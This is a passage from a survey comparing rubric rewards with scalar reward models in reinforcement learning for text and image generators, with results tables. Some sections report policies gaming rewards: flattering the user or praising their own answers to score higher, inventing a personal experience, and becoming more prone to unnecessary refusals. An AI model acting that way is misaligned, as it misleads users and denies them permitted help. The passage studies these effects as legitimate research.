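In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 10,000 rubrics for instruction following, creative writing and emotional support. People wrote some, language models wrote others, and people and models wrote some together. A single rubric was too easy to exploit, but adding large numbers of rubrics indiscriminately brought only marginal gains.

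Training on one kind of rubric could also hurt performance on tasks covered by another. Huang and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-30B-A3B only with rubrics for creativity and empathy, and another only with rubrics for instruction following. The first got better at open-ended writing but fell by 5.9 points on IFEval and by 6.0 on Collie, a test of writing under constraints. The second followed instructions better but fell by 2.2 points on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence. They call this the seesaw effect and report that training on both kinds at once often reduced overall performance.

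To address this, they trained the policy in stages, first on following instructions, using programs and fixed rubrics, and then on creative and social tasks. The final model, Rubicon-preview, averaged 70.5 on seven tests, up from 65.3. It gained 6.2 points on EQ-Bench3 and 4.5 on Collie but lost 1.9 on IFEval. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* later tested the model independently and also found better open-ended answers but lower scores on IFEval and IFBench, a similar test. Staging seems to have reduced the conflict without removing it. Huang and colleagues don't publish scores for a single-stage run with all the rubrics, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

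Criteria within one rubric can also conflict. Suppose someone adds "sounds calm" and "sounds urgent" to the kettle criteria, each with a weight of 1, and every notice meets exactly one of them. Each notice then earns one point from the pair, so the two criteria don't affect which notice scores higher. They still cost money to judge, and each looks useful when examined separately because its verdicts vary between notices.

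*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) examines RLER, a method first used for the research agent DR Tulu that adds and removes rubric criteria automatically. RLER prunes criteria based only on how much their past scores varied, so conflicting criteria could survive in a humour-detection task.

*Rubricon* (2026), whose method is unrelated to Rubicon-preview, instead compares how often responses from stronger and weaker models meet a criterion. If 90% of the stronger models' kettle notices contain the warning and 40% of the weaker models' do, the criterion has an edge of 0.5. Rubricon drafts five rubrics, keeps the one with the highest average edge, and then adds and prunes criteria. The method would probably remove the criterion "sounds calm" if strong models tend to write urgent notices. It could also undervalue a safety requirement that all current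 models meet, since the edge would be zero even though a policy might stop meeting it during training.

### Tracing one edit

In the format that Gunjal and colleagues use, a developer can edit a rubric item's title, description or weight. Suppose the kettle's manufacturer wants more notices to include the phone number and raises that criterion's weight from 2 to 5, which brings the total weight to 13. If the developers saved the verdicts, they can recalculate every reward without calling the judge again. The table shows how the change affects the four notices.

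| Notice | Reward before | Reward after | GRPO advantage before | GRPO advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (all but the warning) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0 | +0.30 |
| B (only the warning) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0 | −0.90 |
| C (warning, phone number, length) | 0.80 | 0.85 | +1.41 | +1.51 |
| D (only the phone number) | 0.20 | 0.38 | −1.41 | −0.90 |

The edit makes training encourage the phone number, as the manufacturer wanted. The advantages of the three notices with a phone number rise from a total of zero to about 0.9. But training also encourages the warning less, because the advantages of the two notices that contain it fall from a total of 1.4 to 0.6. Notice A, which leaves people using a dangerous kettle, now scores higher than notice B. B would score higher again only if the warning had a weight above 8.

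If a criterion is reworded, for example to "Gives the phone number in the first sentence", the old verdicts no longer apply and the judge must check the saved notices again. Under whole-rubric scoring, the judge must also check them again after a change of weight, since there are no separate verdicts to add up, and nobody can predict how much its rating will change.

Rescoring old notices shows which of them score higher under the new reward, but not what the policy will learn to write. To find that out, the developers have to train again and count how many new notices include the phone number and how many still include the warning.

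### What happened when developers changed the rules

Mu and colleagues ran a similar test. They set the weights by hand instead of fitting them, with values ranging from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for disallowed content, and trained a policy. They then multiplied all the weights by ten and trained another policy.

| Hand-set weights | No disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Ideal refusals |
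|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Multiplied by ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

The larger weights had the intended effect on the style of refusals, but unnecessary refusals became slightly more common. With the original weights, the policy almost never refused in the ideal style, although the rules described it just as clearly. A developer who assumed the policy would follow the rules would have been wrong, probably because the scalar model's preferences outweighed them.

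Even a well-weighted rule needs suitable training prompts. The RBR policy at first responded poorly to people who mentioned self-harm, where the rules require an empathetic refusal. The researchers fixed this without changing the reward, by increasing the number of such prompts from about a quarter of the number of safe requests to roughly the same number. The other safety measures didn't get worse.

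Edits to the reward that seem equally sensible can have different effects. In the medical experiments with weighted sums, adding one criterion about relevance recovered some of the lost appropriateness, while revising the weights recovered none.

Huang and colleagues examined rollouts with suspiciously high rewards and found that the policy often opened by praising the user's question or closed by praising its own answer. They added a check to their rubrics that sets the reward to zero for either kind of praise, and used it in all later stages. They report that this prevented sudden jumps in reward and let them train for longer, but give no figures.

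They also present rubrics as a way to control style. One rubric, called Plain Narrative, asks for short, plain sentences and understated emotion. Asked when it had felt most alive, the original model replied that it has no such experiences and offered to help the user explore the question. The trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, with the line "My body was a symphony of ache". Training changed the style, but that line isn't plain or restrained, and the story is invented. A single example can't show how well the rubric works in general, but this one suggests that the judge was lenient in scoring plainness and that no criterion penalised a false claim of personal experience.

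In *AMARIS* (2026), a language model edits the rubric during training. The developers set some criteria, called anchors, that the model cannot change. The model must list every change it makes to the others and what it learned, for example that a criterion for wit encourages sarcasm. Its instructions include a warning that drastic changes can destabilise a policy that is learning well. People can review the record afterwards to see when the standard changed, which is more than many evolving rubrics offer, but they directly control only the anchors.

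Some rubric edits may change scores no more than generating the rubric again would. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains safer AI agents, compared rubrics on 200 training examples. Scores from GPT-5.1's rubrics differed from those of a human-revised version by 0.115 on average. When GPT-5.1 wrote the rubrics five separate times, the scores differed by about as much, 0.120. The human revisions consistently pushed in one direction, mostly making the rubrics stricter, while differences between repeated drafts may be random. A test of an edit should therefore keep the rest of the rubric fixed to exclude this variation.

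### Changing what a scalar model rewards

Developers can also change a scalar reward, and the options differ mainly in precision and speed. Reweighting is the quickest option for a model that scores attributes separately. ArmoRM's developers could favour coherence over helpfulness by adjusting the weights and recalculating the reward from the same attribute scores. They could not add a requirement for a phone number this way, because none of the 19 attributes covers it.

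Another option is a reward model that takes written principles as input along with the response. Sparrow's rule model did this, as does Rubric-RM, from *OpenRubrics*. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling* develops the idea by training the rubric writer and the reward model in turns, holding one fixed while training the other. In principle, a developer can change the standard by editing the text, without retraining the reward model. However, training rewards the rubric writer for rubrics that help predict existing preference labels, so if a developer adds a principle that contradicts those preferences, the reward model may not apply it.

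Collecting new comparisons is the slowest way to change the reward. In Mu and colleagues' project, some annotators preferred responses about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help users in other countries. Correcting this in a preference model can mean writing new instructions, explaining them to the annotators, discarding or relabelling old data, and training the model again. The rule-based version corrects it with one statement that counts giving specific resources as undesirable in these responses. The researchers still had to adjust the judge's instructions several times before its judgments were accurate, but each correction applied to all the data at once.

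Only the developers who train the model can use these options, including rubric edits, because the policy doesn't change until they run reinforcement learning again. A company that uses someone else's finished model can't change the notices by rewriting the kettle rubric. Claims of "user control", which Feng and colleagues also make for image generators, therefore usually refer to control by developers.

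The company can instead put its criteria in the prompt. A model can meet far more of them this way, as Qwen2.5-7B did in the self-distillation experiments by Rezaei and colleagues. The person writing the prompt has immediate control, but only over responses to prompts that include the criteria.

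## Which reward trains better language models

Very few experiments compare a rubric reward with a scalar reward model while keeping the rest of the training the same. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* comes closest. Checklists did best on instruction-following tests, but a scalar model did best on general chat, so the results only partly support the title.

### Checklists and reward models on the same instructions

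Every policy in the main comparison started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and all the methods used the same pool of user instructions. The researchers sampled two responses to each instruction and used each method to label one of them as chosen. For each method, they then trained a policy with DPO on the 40% of pairs that the method separated most clearly.

In the results table, the IFEval column averages four versions of that test's score, and the FollowBench column gives the share of responses that met every constraint. The Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval scores are the policy's win rates against GPT-4 on typical user requests, as judged by a language model.

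| Preferences chosen by | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Skywork, 27B | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |

Only the checklists improved the policy on all five tests. Their advantage was clearest on FollowBench, where both scalar models made the policy worse. FollowBench instructions have up to five constraints. On those with five, the policy trained with checklists met all of them 61.8% of the time, compared with 54.4% before training, 56.5% with Skywork and 49.7% with ArmoRM.

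The difference was largest for constraints on content, such as a requirement to consider inflation when explaining how strong economic data might affect the Federal Reserve's decision on interest rates. Checklists raised the score on these constraints from 60.0% to 66.4%, while ArmoRM lowered it to 58.4% and Skywork to 52.8%. The researchers suggest that a checklist makes the policy attend to the whole instruction, whereas other rewards may let it neglect parts.

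The IFEval results are less clear. The researchers warn that their policies' scores on this test vary enough for small differences to be noise, and the checklist policy gained only 1.3 points. Skywork's loss depends on how strictly the test treats formatting. Under the loose version, which tidies up a response before checking it, the share of prompts with every constraint met rose slightly, from 75.0% to 75.8%. Under the strict version it fell from 72.5% to 68.0%. (Skywork's four published scores actually average 76.4 rather than 76.0, which doesn't change its position.)

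Skywork raised the win rate on AlpacaEval by 11.3 points, compared with 2.7 for the checklists. Longer responses account for part of the gap, but after a correction for length Skywork still led the checklists by 41.5% to 37.1%. ArmoRM also beat the checklists, at 38.1%. On Arena-Hard, Skywork led the checklists by only half a point, or 1.9 points after a correction for style.

Accuracy at picking the better response did not predict these results well. On the original RewardBench, Skywork beat checklist scores in every category for which the study gives both results, including 89.9% against 80.7% on difficult chat pairs. Yet the policy trained with Skywork did worse than the one trained with checklists on three of the five tests. The RewardBench comparison is a little unfair to checklists because the researchers wrote those checklists without looking at any responses, the weaker of their two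 methods.

### Tests that resemble the reward

Each kind of reward did best on tests that score responses in a similar way. InFoBench's yes/no questions are almost a checklist, and IFEval checks constraints with programs, as the checklist method does for some items. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are based on overall preferences between two responses, the same kind of judgement Skywork was trained on.

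This makes it hard to name a general winner. A developer whose users give detailed instructions has good reason to care about FollowBench, while one whose users care more about writing quality may get more from a scalar model. The resemblance also doesn't always produce a large advantage. ArmoRM, which has no prompt-specific criteria, finished only 0.6 points behind the checklists on InFoBench.

### The size of the judge and other differences

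The judge that applied the checklists, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, has nearly three times as many parameters as the Skywork model and nine times as many as ArmoRM. The checklist study lists its reliance on a larger model as a limitation. Judging with checklists also used far more compute.

Two control experiments suggest that the checklist added something the larger judge didn't provide by itself. When the same judge rated whole responses without a checklist, the policy scored 3.4 to 8.0 points lower than the checklist policy on the five tests, and slightly lower than the untrained model on every one. Training the policy to imitate the 72B model's own responses lowered its scores on every test except AlpacaEval. However, the study didn't test the checklists with a smaller judge, so it can't show whether they would still beat Skywork with a judge of Skywork's size.

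The checklist method also differed from the control in ways that have little to do with breaking an instruction into criteria. It used programs to score some items. Without them, the FollowBench score was still 73.8%, well above the control's 70.3%. Every checklist also included the fixed item that requires a direct and suitable response. A similar criterion recovered a good deal of lost quality in the medical experiments with weighted sums, so this item may account for part of the gain.

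The researchers also chose training pairs differently. For the scalar models, they kept the pairs with the largest gap in total score, and for checklists, the pairs with the largest gap on any single item. Suppose two kettle notices differ only in the phone number, which is worth 2 of the rubric's 10 points. The judge might score that item 100 for one notice and 0 for the other, but the weighted totals would differ by only 20. A filter based on single items would probably keep this pair, while a filter based on totals might drop it. Such pairs teach the policy about one specific requirement, which is what FollowBench tests. The scalar models had no items to filter by, so separate scores have a real advantage here, but it lies in selecting data rather than judging it.

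The models' origins may also matter. The checklist judge and the policy are both Qwen models, while Skywork's reward model is built on Gemma and ArmoRM on Llama. Malik and colleagues found that reward models from a different model family than the policy often failed to improve it under PPO. It is unclear how far this applies to DPO, which uses the reward only to choose between two finished responses.

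That last point also limits what the comparison can show about reinforcement learning, because the policy could not generate new responses that exploited the reward. A scalar model or checklist that ranks two ordinary responses well might do badly after hundreds of optimisation steps.

### Rubrics against a judge without one

Gunjal and colleagues let the policy generate new responses throughout training, but they did not compare rubric rewards with a trained preference model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps in separate runs on medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On HealthBench, the model trained with their best rubric reward scored up to 31% higher than the model trained with Direct-Likert, which uses the judge's overall rating from 1 to 10 as the reward. On GPQA-Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test, the advantage was up to 7%.

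Both figures are relative, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 24% to about 31%, not 55%. The size of the gain depends heavily on the set-up. In two other HealthBench experiments in the same study, rubrics outperformed an overall rating by about 10% in the first and by 50% in the second, which trained on prompts from HealthBench itself.

The best version used whole-rubric scoring rather than a weighted sum of separate verdicts. The importance labels don't seem to have helped much, since a run on HealthBench prompts scored 38.8% without them and 37.2% with them. These results are good evidence for showing a judge explicit criteria, but much weaker evidence for adding up weighted verdicts.

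Reference answers complicate the comparison with Direct-Likert. The rubrics gave the judge facts from those answers, while the Direct-Likert judge had to rely on its training for them.

In the study's experiment on HealthBench prompts, rubrics beat the overall rating by 12 points when only the rubric writer had reference answers, by 8 points when neither side had them, and by 4 points when both did.

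Even without a reference, a stronger model might have passed its own knowledge to the judge through the rubric. This doesn't explain much of the eight-point advantage, because rubrics from a Qwen model with only 7 billion parameters worked almost as well, and that model is unlikely to have added much to GPT-4o-mini's medical knowledge. It seems more likely that writing the requirements down made the judge apply a more consistent standard.

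HealthBench favours rubric rewards in another way, because it grades responses against rubrics. A policy that has learned to cover many likely criteria will score well even if its answers are badly suited to the person asking, as happened with weighted sums in the ProRubric study. GPT-4o-mini also judged both the training rollouts and the final test, so any bias towards certain phrasing would raise both scores.

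GPQA-Diamond avoids both problems because each question has one correct option. The researchers averaged each policy's results over ten runs with the options in different orders. The gain on this benchmark suggests that the policy learned more than how to satisfy rubrics. But the science rubrics also came from reference answers, so training with them rewarded correct conclusions more reliably than Direct-Likert could. Reference-Likert also used reference answers, and the researchers describe the rubrics' advantage over it as small but consistent.

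### A preference model that reads a rubric

Rubric-RM, which Liu and colleagues present in *OpenRubrics*, combines written criteria with training on preferences. Its rubrics contain both hard rules stated in the prompt and principles that describe less obvious qualities of a good response.

One test prompt calls for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other judge models of similar size chose a longer response that broke this limit. Rubric-RM listed the limit as a hard rule and rejected the longer response for breaking it. For the kettle notice, Rubric-RM would produce a hard rule about the 100 words, and perhaps a principle about making the danger clear.

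Liu and colleagues used Rubric-RM's choices to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO and compared the resulting policy with the policies from the checklist study. The last two columns of the table show Arena-Hard scores corrected for style and AlpacaEval scores corrected for length.

| Preferences chosen by | IFEval | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, corrected | AlpacaEval, corrected |
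|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | 76.0 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| Checklists, 72B judge | 78.6 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 | 48.4 | 37.1 |
| Rubric-RM, two 8B models | 79.5 | 83.0 | 52.9 | 47.0 | 53.1 | 41.3 |

Rubric-RM kept most of the checklists' advantage in following instructions and roughly matched Skywork on chat, averaging 48.6 over the four chat scores compared with Skywork's 47.9. Because Rubric-RM's two models together are smaller than Skywork, this result weakens the suspicion that rubrics need a very large judge to compete. It also suggests that a reward can use explicit criteria without losing what models learn about writing from preference data.

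The differences of a point or two are not reliable, however, because Liu and colleagues copied most of the baseline scores from the checklist study. When they tested the published checklist policy themselves, it scored 81.5 on InFoBench instead of 84.1, and the untrained model scored 76.0 instead of 78.1. The checklist method's gain was similar, at 5.5 points compared with the original 6.0, but scores from the two laboratories can't safely be ranked against each other. Rubric-RM's 83.0, for example, is higher than one score for the checklist policy and lower than the other.

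On IFBench, a harder test of precise instructions, the policy trained with checklists scored 28.2, the same as the model before training, while the policy trained with Rubric-RM scored 30.3. Checklists improved instruction following in their own study, but that improvement evidently didn't carry over to every test. On WildBench, which uses real user requests, the scores were 48.7 before training, 50.5 with checklists and 53.6 with Rubric-RM.

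Rubric-RM takes both responses as input and only has to choose between them, whereas Skywork scores each response separately. This gives Rubric-RM an advantage over the scalar models that doesn't come from its rubrics. A fair test of the rubrics would compare Rubric-RM with a model trained on the same data to make the same pairwise choice without a rubric.

In the medical experiments, training raised the policy's HealthBench score from 21.6 to 22.5 with ArmoRM's choices, 22.7 with RM-R1-7B's, and 23.8 with Rubric-RM's. RM-R1-7B is a pairwise judge that reasons at length before choosing. Rubric-RM's lead over it is about one point, but HealthBench grades with rubrics, and the two judges were trained on different data.

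Two scalar reward models supplied the preferences for Rubric-RM's medical and science data. One was a 2025 Skywork model, a generation newer than the one in the table. Liu and colleagues didn't train a policy directly on that model's preferences, so their results can't show whether turning those preferences into rubrics improved the reward or only preserved information already in the scalar models.

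### Separate scores and comparisons with the same rubric

A choice between two responses suits DPO, but GRPO needs a reward for every rollout in a group. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) compares several ways to get those rewards from a judge with a rubric, for policies that write long answers to open-ended questions. It shows that results depend heavily on how developers use the judge, but it doesn't settle whether rubric rewards train better models than scalar reward models do.

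In the simplest versions, the judge scores each rollout separately, either with one rating for the whole rubric or with a verdict on each criterion. These versions reached an average overall score of 38.98. When the judge compared every pair of rollouts instead, the score rose to 46.25. With eight rollouts, this takes 28 comparisons per prompt.

The tournament version divides the rollouts into small groups, and the judge picks winners from each group to go through to the next round. Three tournaments take 21 judge calls per prompt, and each rollout's reward depends on how it fared. The resulting policy scored 52.28, and training took 68 hours, compared with 89 for the full set of comparisons.

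The study attributes the weakness of separate scores to poor calibration, because a judge that sees one response at a time can't easily tell how it ranks among the others. For example, a judge might give 8 out of 10 to three of our four kettle notices when reading them one by one, but rank them easily side by side. The 13-point gap between separate scores and tournaments is larger than most of the gaps between rubrics and scalar models in the DPO experiments. So if a rubric judge loses to a scalar model, the reason may be that the developer used the rubric poorly.

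None of these three studies makes the most informative comparison, which would be to train a scalar model and a rubric judge from the same base model and preferences, with similar compute, and then run the same reinforcement learning with each. The checklist and *OpenRubrics* studies include scalar models but train on pairs collected in advance. *Rubrics as Rewards* uses online reinforcement learning but has no scalar model.

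### What developers report using

In some technical reports, developers of large models state which reward they chose for tasks without an answer key. DeepSeek's reports show a gradual move towards rubrics. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model itself judged responses to open-ended questions, with several votes on each decision. Taking six votes raised its average score on the original RewardBench from 87.0 to 89.6. A year later, DeepSeek-V3.2 used a generative reward model for general tasks, with a separate rubric for each prompt.

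*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops scalar reward models altogether. For tasks that are hard to verify, its developers prepared training data with rubrics and had the policy itself evaluate the responses as a generative reward model. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to judge as well as to write, so its reasoning ability should improve both. The largest version has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token, so judging with it takes far more compute than running a scalar model with 8 billion parameters.

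The rubric rewards affect the released model only indirectly. DeepSeek first uses GRPO to train specialist models for different domains. It then trains a single student to match the probabilities of more than ten of these specialists on the student's own responses. A weakness in the rubrics could reach the released model through what the specialists learned.

The report says that this approach performs better and needs few human annotations, while a conventional scalar model needs many. Its description of the reward includes no figures to support the claim of better performance. A developer might switch to rubrics to avoid collecting thousands of comparisons, even if the trained policies were equally good, so the switch isn't strong evidence that rubrics train better policies. A policy that judges itself may also reward its own mistakes.

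Rubrics are now commonly used to score research reports, which are long and have many separate requirements. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a model that searches for sources and writes answers with citations. Each question has its own weighted rubric, and a judge scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. The paper argues that concrete criteria leave less room for the judge's biases and make scores more consistent between runs.

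Other developers still train a reward model on preferences for general requests. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), StepFun's technical report on an open model, describes a generative reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference response. The reward depends on the model's confidence that the new response is better, with a penalty for excessive length. StepFun trained the reward model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, using a loss much like the one for a scalar reward model.

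For research reports, the same developers instead use a rubric, and the judge marks each requirement as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. This split fits the checklist study, in which learned preferences did best on general chat and written criteria did best on requests with many specific requirements.

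## Which reward trains better image generators

The main experiments on text never compare a scalar reward model and a rubric under the same online reinforcement learning, but several experiments on image generators do. In these, rubrics are better for training a generator to follow the details of a prompt, learned preference scores remain competitive on visual appeal, and combining the two usually works better than either alone.

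### How RubricRL scores an image

RubricRL, a method from Feng and colleagues, uses OpenAI's o4-mini both to write the rubrics and to apply them. For each prompt, o4-mini writes up to ten criteria, with eight suggested categories to draw on, such as object counts, spatial relations, visible text and aesthetic quality. The researchers repeat this several times with the categories in a different order, so that no category benefits from its place in the list, and pool the results. Then o4-mini picks the ten most important criteria from the pool. It builds each prompt's rubric only once, before training.

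One example prompt is for a photo of a white cat playing soccer with a brown dog that wears a navy-and-white striped sweater. The criteria include exactly one white cat, exactly one brown dog, the right stripes on the sweater, and a sharp image with realistic lighting. During training, o4-mini receives an image with one criterion at a time and returns 1 if the image fully meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the share of criteria met, so an image whose only faults are a second dog and a plain sweater would earn 0.8.

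Feng and colleagues' reward is a plain mean of ten criteria, each weighted 0.1, although their abstract mentions a prompt-adaptive weighting mechanism. Only the choice of criteria adapts to the prompt. If a prompt includes a dog and four of the ten criteria are about it, those four determine 40% of the reward.

### Choosing four rollouts from sixteen

For token-based generators, RubricRL samples 16 images per prompt and scores them all, but GRPO trains on only four. Some are the highest-scoring images, which serve as examples of what the policy should produce more often. The rest are chosen at random from the remaining images to provide contrast.

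The researchers tested the selection step on GenEval, a benchmark with short prompts about objects, colours, counts and positions, where an object detector checks the images. The policy passed 83.5% of the checks with four ordinary rollouts and 84.7% with four chosen from 16. Choosing from 32 gave 83.3%, and choosing from 64 gave 83.4%. The gain from choosing among 16 also disappeared when GRPO calculated advantages using the mean and standard deviation of all 16 images instead of the chosen four, which gave 83.4%. Differences of about a point could be noise, so the selection step is probably not what makes RubricRL work.

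### The same training with different rewards

Feng and colleagues trained two token-based generators and two diffusion models. For each model, they changed only the reward and kept the training method (GRPO or DiffusionNFT) and its settings fixed. HPSv2 and UnifiedReward are the learned preference rewards in the table. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt and was not trained on preferences. X-Omni is a fixed mixture of several automatic scores.

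| Reward | Phi3, 3.8B | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Qwen-Image | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 76.2% | 52.4% | 84.1% | 81.2% |
| CLIPScore | 80.9% | 56.7% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| HPSv2 | 80.4% | 55.6% | 79.4% | 80.2% |
| UnifiedReward | 80.0% | 57.3% | 81.7% | 82.8% |
| X-Omni | 80.8% | 55.7% | 85.4% | 83.3% |
| RubricRL | 84.7% | 60.1% | 90.9% | 89.7% |

RubricRL had the highest GenEval score with all four generators. Both preference rewards lowered Qwen-Image's score from its level before training, and HPSv2 also lowered FLUX's. Training a policy worked better than using the rubric to pick images from an untrained one. Generating eight images per prompt with the untrained Phi3 model and keeping the best four gave a score of 79.3%.

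RubricRL's lead was much smaller on DPG-Bench, which uses long, detailed prompts. It scored 86.23 with Qwen-Image, against 85.96 for UnifiedReward, and its lead over the next-best reward was at most 1.2 points with the other generators. A third preference reward, LLaVA-Reward-Phi, has exactly the same scores as the untrained Qwen2.5 model in every category of both benchmarks. Either that training run changed nothing or the table contains a copying error, so it's best to ignore that comparison.

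### How much the judge and the criteria contribute

CLIP, the model behind HPSv2, is far smaller and older than o4-mini. In a supplement, Feng and colleagues retrained Phi3 with each of three open Qwen2.5-VL models as the judge instead of o4-mini. The GenEval score was 81.2% with the 32-billion-parameter judge, only 0.4 points higher than with CLIPScore. It was 79.6% with the 7-billion-parameter judge and 79.1% with the 3-billion-parameter one, both below the scores with HPSv2 and UnifiedReward. Most of RubricRL's lead therefore depends on a very capable judge.

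The rubrics also closely match the benchmarks. The instructions for picking the final ten criteria reserve six or seven places for "GenEval-priority" criteria, such as object identity, colour, position and number, and the rest for "DPG-priority" criteria about visual quality. HPSv2 was trained on general human choices, without such instructions. GenEval's detector is independent of o4-mini, so the policy did learn to draw the requested objects more reliably, but the result is weaker evidence about requests that depend on mood, composition or style.

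In other experiments on Phi3, the GenEval score varied with the number of criteria and the scoring format. It was 78.7% with four criteria per prompt and 84.3% with 12, slightly below the result for ten. With graded scores in the rubric, the GenEval result was 81.7%, three points lower than with yes/no verdicts.

The judge is also expensive. Scoring sixteen images on ten criteria takes 160 verdicts per prompt, and the researchers estimate that o4-mini cost about $1,180 for each of the three passes through the training data. Each pass took 35 hours, compared with 17 for CLIPScore.

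### Human checks, counting and user control

Ten annotators checked 1,000 rubric criteria from 100 prompts. They judged 98.1% consistent with the prompt and found that fewer than 1% added a requirement the prompt didn't contain. They agreed with o4-mini's verdicts 94.8% of the time. In a second study, people chose the best image for each of 100 prompts and picked RubricRL's most often. In a third, people compared pairs of images, and their choices agreed with RubricRL's reward more often than with HPSv2 or a mixture of automatic scores called AR-GRPO. These last two studies provide evidence that the benchmarks don't, although 100 prompts is a small sample.

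The judge's clearest weakness is counting. It miscounted overlapping zebras, tangled bicycles and extra poles beside traffic lights, mostly in poor images. Feng and colleagues blame this for the small Qwen2.5 generator's result on GenEval's counting prompts, where RubricRL lowered its score from 25.0% to 24.7%. That drop is about one image in 320, so it matters less than the gains from two rewards that take less compute. CLIPScore raised the same score to 27.5%, and AR-GRPO raised it to 29.7%. With Phi3, which draws better images, RubricRL raised the counting score from 45.6% to 61.3%.

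The researchers also blame o4-mini's miscounting for a larger fall, from 84.3 to 68.0, in a DPG-Bench category that includes many counting questions. That can't be the main cause, because training with CLIPScore, which doesn't use o4-mini, lowered the score to 67.6.

Feng and colleagues also say that users can adjust what the reward favours by editing the system prompt. This is plausible, since the supplement describes the list of categories as editable, but neither the paper nor the supplement reports an experiment that trained a new policy with an edited list.

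### Checklists with dependencies

GenEval's prompts come from templates, but people ask for much more complicated pictures. Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) used prompts from Arena, a website where visitors submit prompts and vote on the resulting images, in *Arena-T2I Hard*. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev on 10,000 of these prompts with a version of GRPO for image generators.

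Their checklist has about 18 yes/no questions per prompt, arranged by dependency. For a picture of a red kettle, "Is the kettle red?" depends on "Is there a kettle?" If there is no kettle, the colour question fails automatically, so a red teapot can't earn credit for being red. A strict gate of this kind did worse than a plain weighted sum in text, but it helped for images, where the policy without the dependencies won only 45.8% of comparisons against the full method. Dependencies between image details are probably easier to get right, because a missing object can't have a colour, whereas part of a text can still be useful when another part is missing.

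To compare policies, Ban and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash choose between the policies' images on 1,000 new prompts, using instructions from MMRB2, a benchmark for reward models that handle text and images. Preference rewards used alone gave mixed results. Policies trained with PickScore, a reward model built from about 500,000 human choices, beat the untrained model in 52.2% of comparisons with Stable Diffusion and 60.8% with FLUX. Policies trained with HPSv3, a larger and newer successor to HPSv2, won only 32.9% and 50.7%. Adding four preference rewards together also did worse than PickScore, at 38.2% and 51.0%.

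Training Stable Diffusion on HPSv3 raised its HPSv3 score by 33% but lowered its checklist score by about 14%, even though the people who labelled HPSv3's training data had considered faithfulness to the prompt. Training on the checklist alone raised the checklist score by 8% but didn't improve either preference score.

Ban and colleagues then combined the checklist with PickScore, standardising each reward separately as GDPO does. With FLUX, this raised the checklist score by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. Training on the checklist alone raised the checklist score by only 6.8%.

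Human voters confirmed the ranking for Stable Diffusion. In 1,899 votes, they preferred the combined policy to the PickScore policy 56.2% of the time and to the untrained model 55.9% of the time. The combined policy's overall win rate was higher, at 64.1%, because it includes comparisons with an ImageReward policy that lost 95.5% of the time.

### Where a learned preference score does better

Visual appeal is hard to write down as criteria. Ban and colleagues tried replacing PickScore, a preference model, with a second checklist of about ten questions on aesthetics. The resulting policy won 48.3% of comparisons against the original combination and took roughly ten times as much computation. The quality gap is small, given that win rates in the main experiment varied by up to 1.2 points between repeated rounds, so the savings in computation are a better argument for PickScore here.

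A policy trained with their version of RubricRL, a flat list of about ten questions that mixed content and aesthetics, won 46% of comparisons against the policy trained on the two checklists. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions, so this isn't an exact replication of RubricRL.

Feng and colleagues' own results show the same pattern, but only for one generator. They measured aesthetic quality with a separate predictor that no reward used in training. For Qwen-Image, HPSv2 raised the score from 5.33 to 5.78, while RubricRL raised it to 5.68. But for Phi3, RubricRL produced the highest score, 5.36, compared with 5.29 for HPSv2. A few criteria about realism and composition can evidently make pictures look considerably better, especially when the generator starts from a low level.

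### A larger preference model and two checklists

The preference models in these comparisons are fairly small, and a better one might make the checklist unnecessary. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a much stronger one, starting from Qwen3.6-27B and using about 5 million Arena votes on images from more than 100 generators. The checklist judge is also Qwen3.6-27B, so both rewards come from models of the same size, unlike in the RubricRL experiments.

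The researchers trained FLUX.2-dev, a generator with 32 billion parameters, using DiffusionNFT. They also added a second checklist that penalises things the prompt didn't ask for. It applies only to prompts that leave little room for additions, such as a request for a spaceship seen from above with no background. A request for an Impressionist country road is exempt, because the user would probably not object to a few added flowers.

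The table shows how often each policy beat the untrained model on 1,000 prompts, according to two judges. Each row with a preference reward has results for the new Arena model and for PickScore.

| Reward | Arena model, Gemini 3.5 Flash | PickScore, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Arena model, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference alone | 50.7% | 46.1% | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| First checklist alone | 36.6% | 36.6% | 36.7% | 36.7% |
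| Preference and first checklist | 58.9% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 53.7% |
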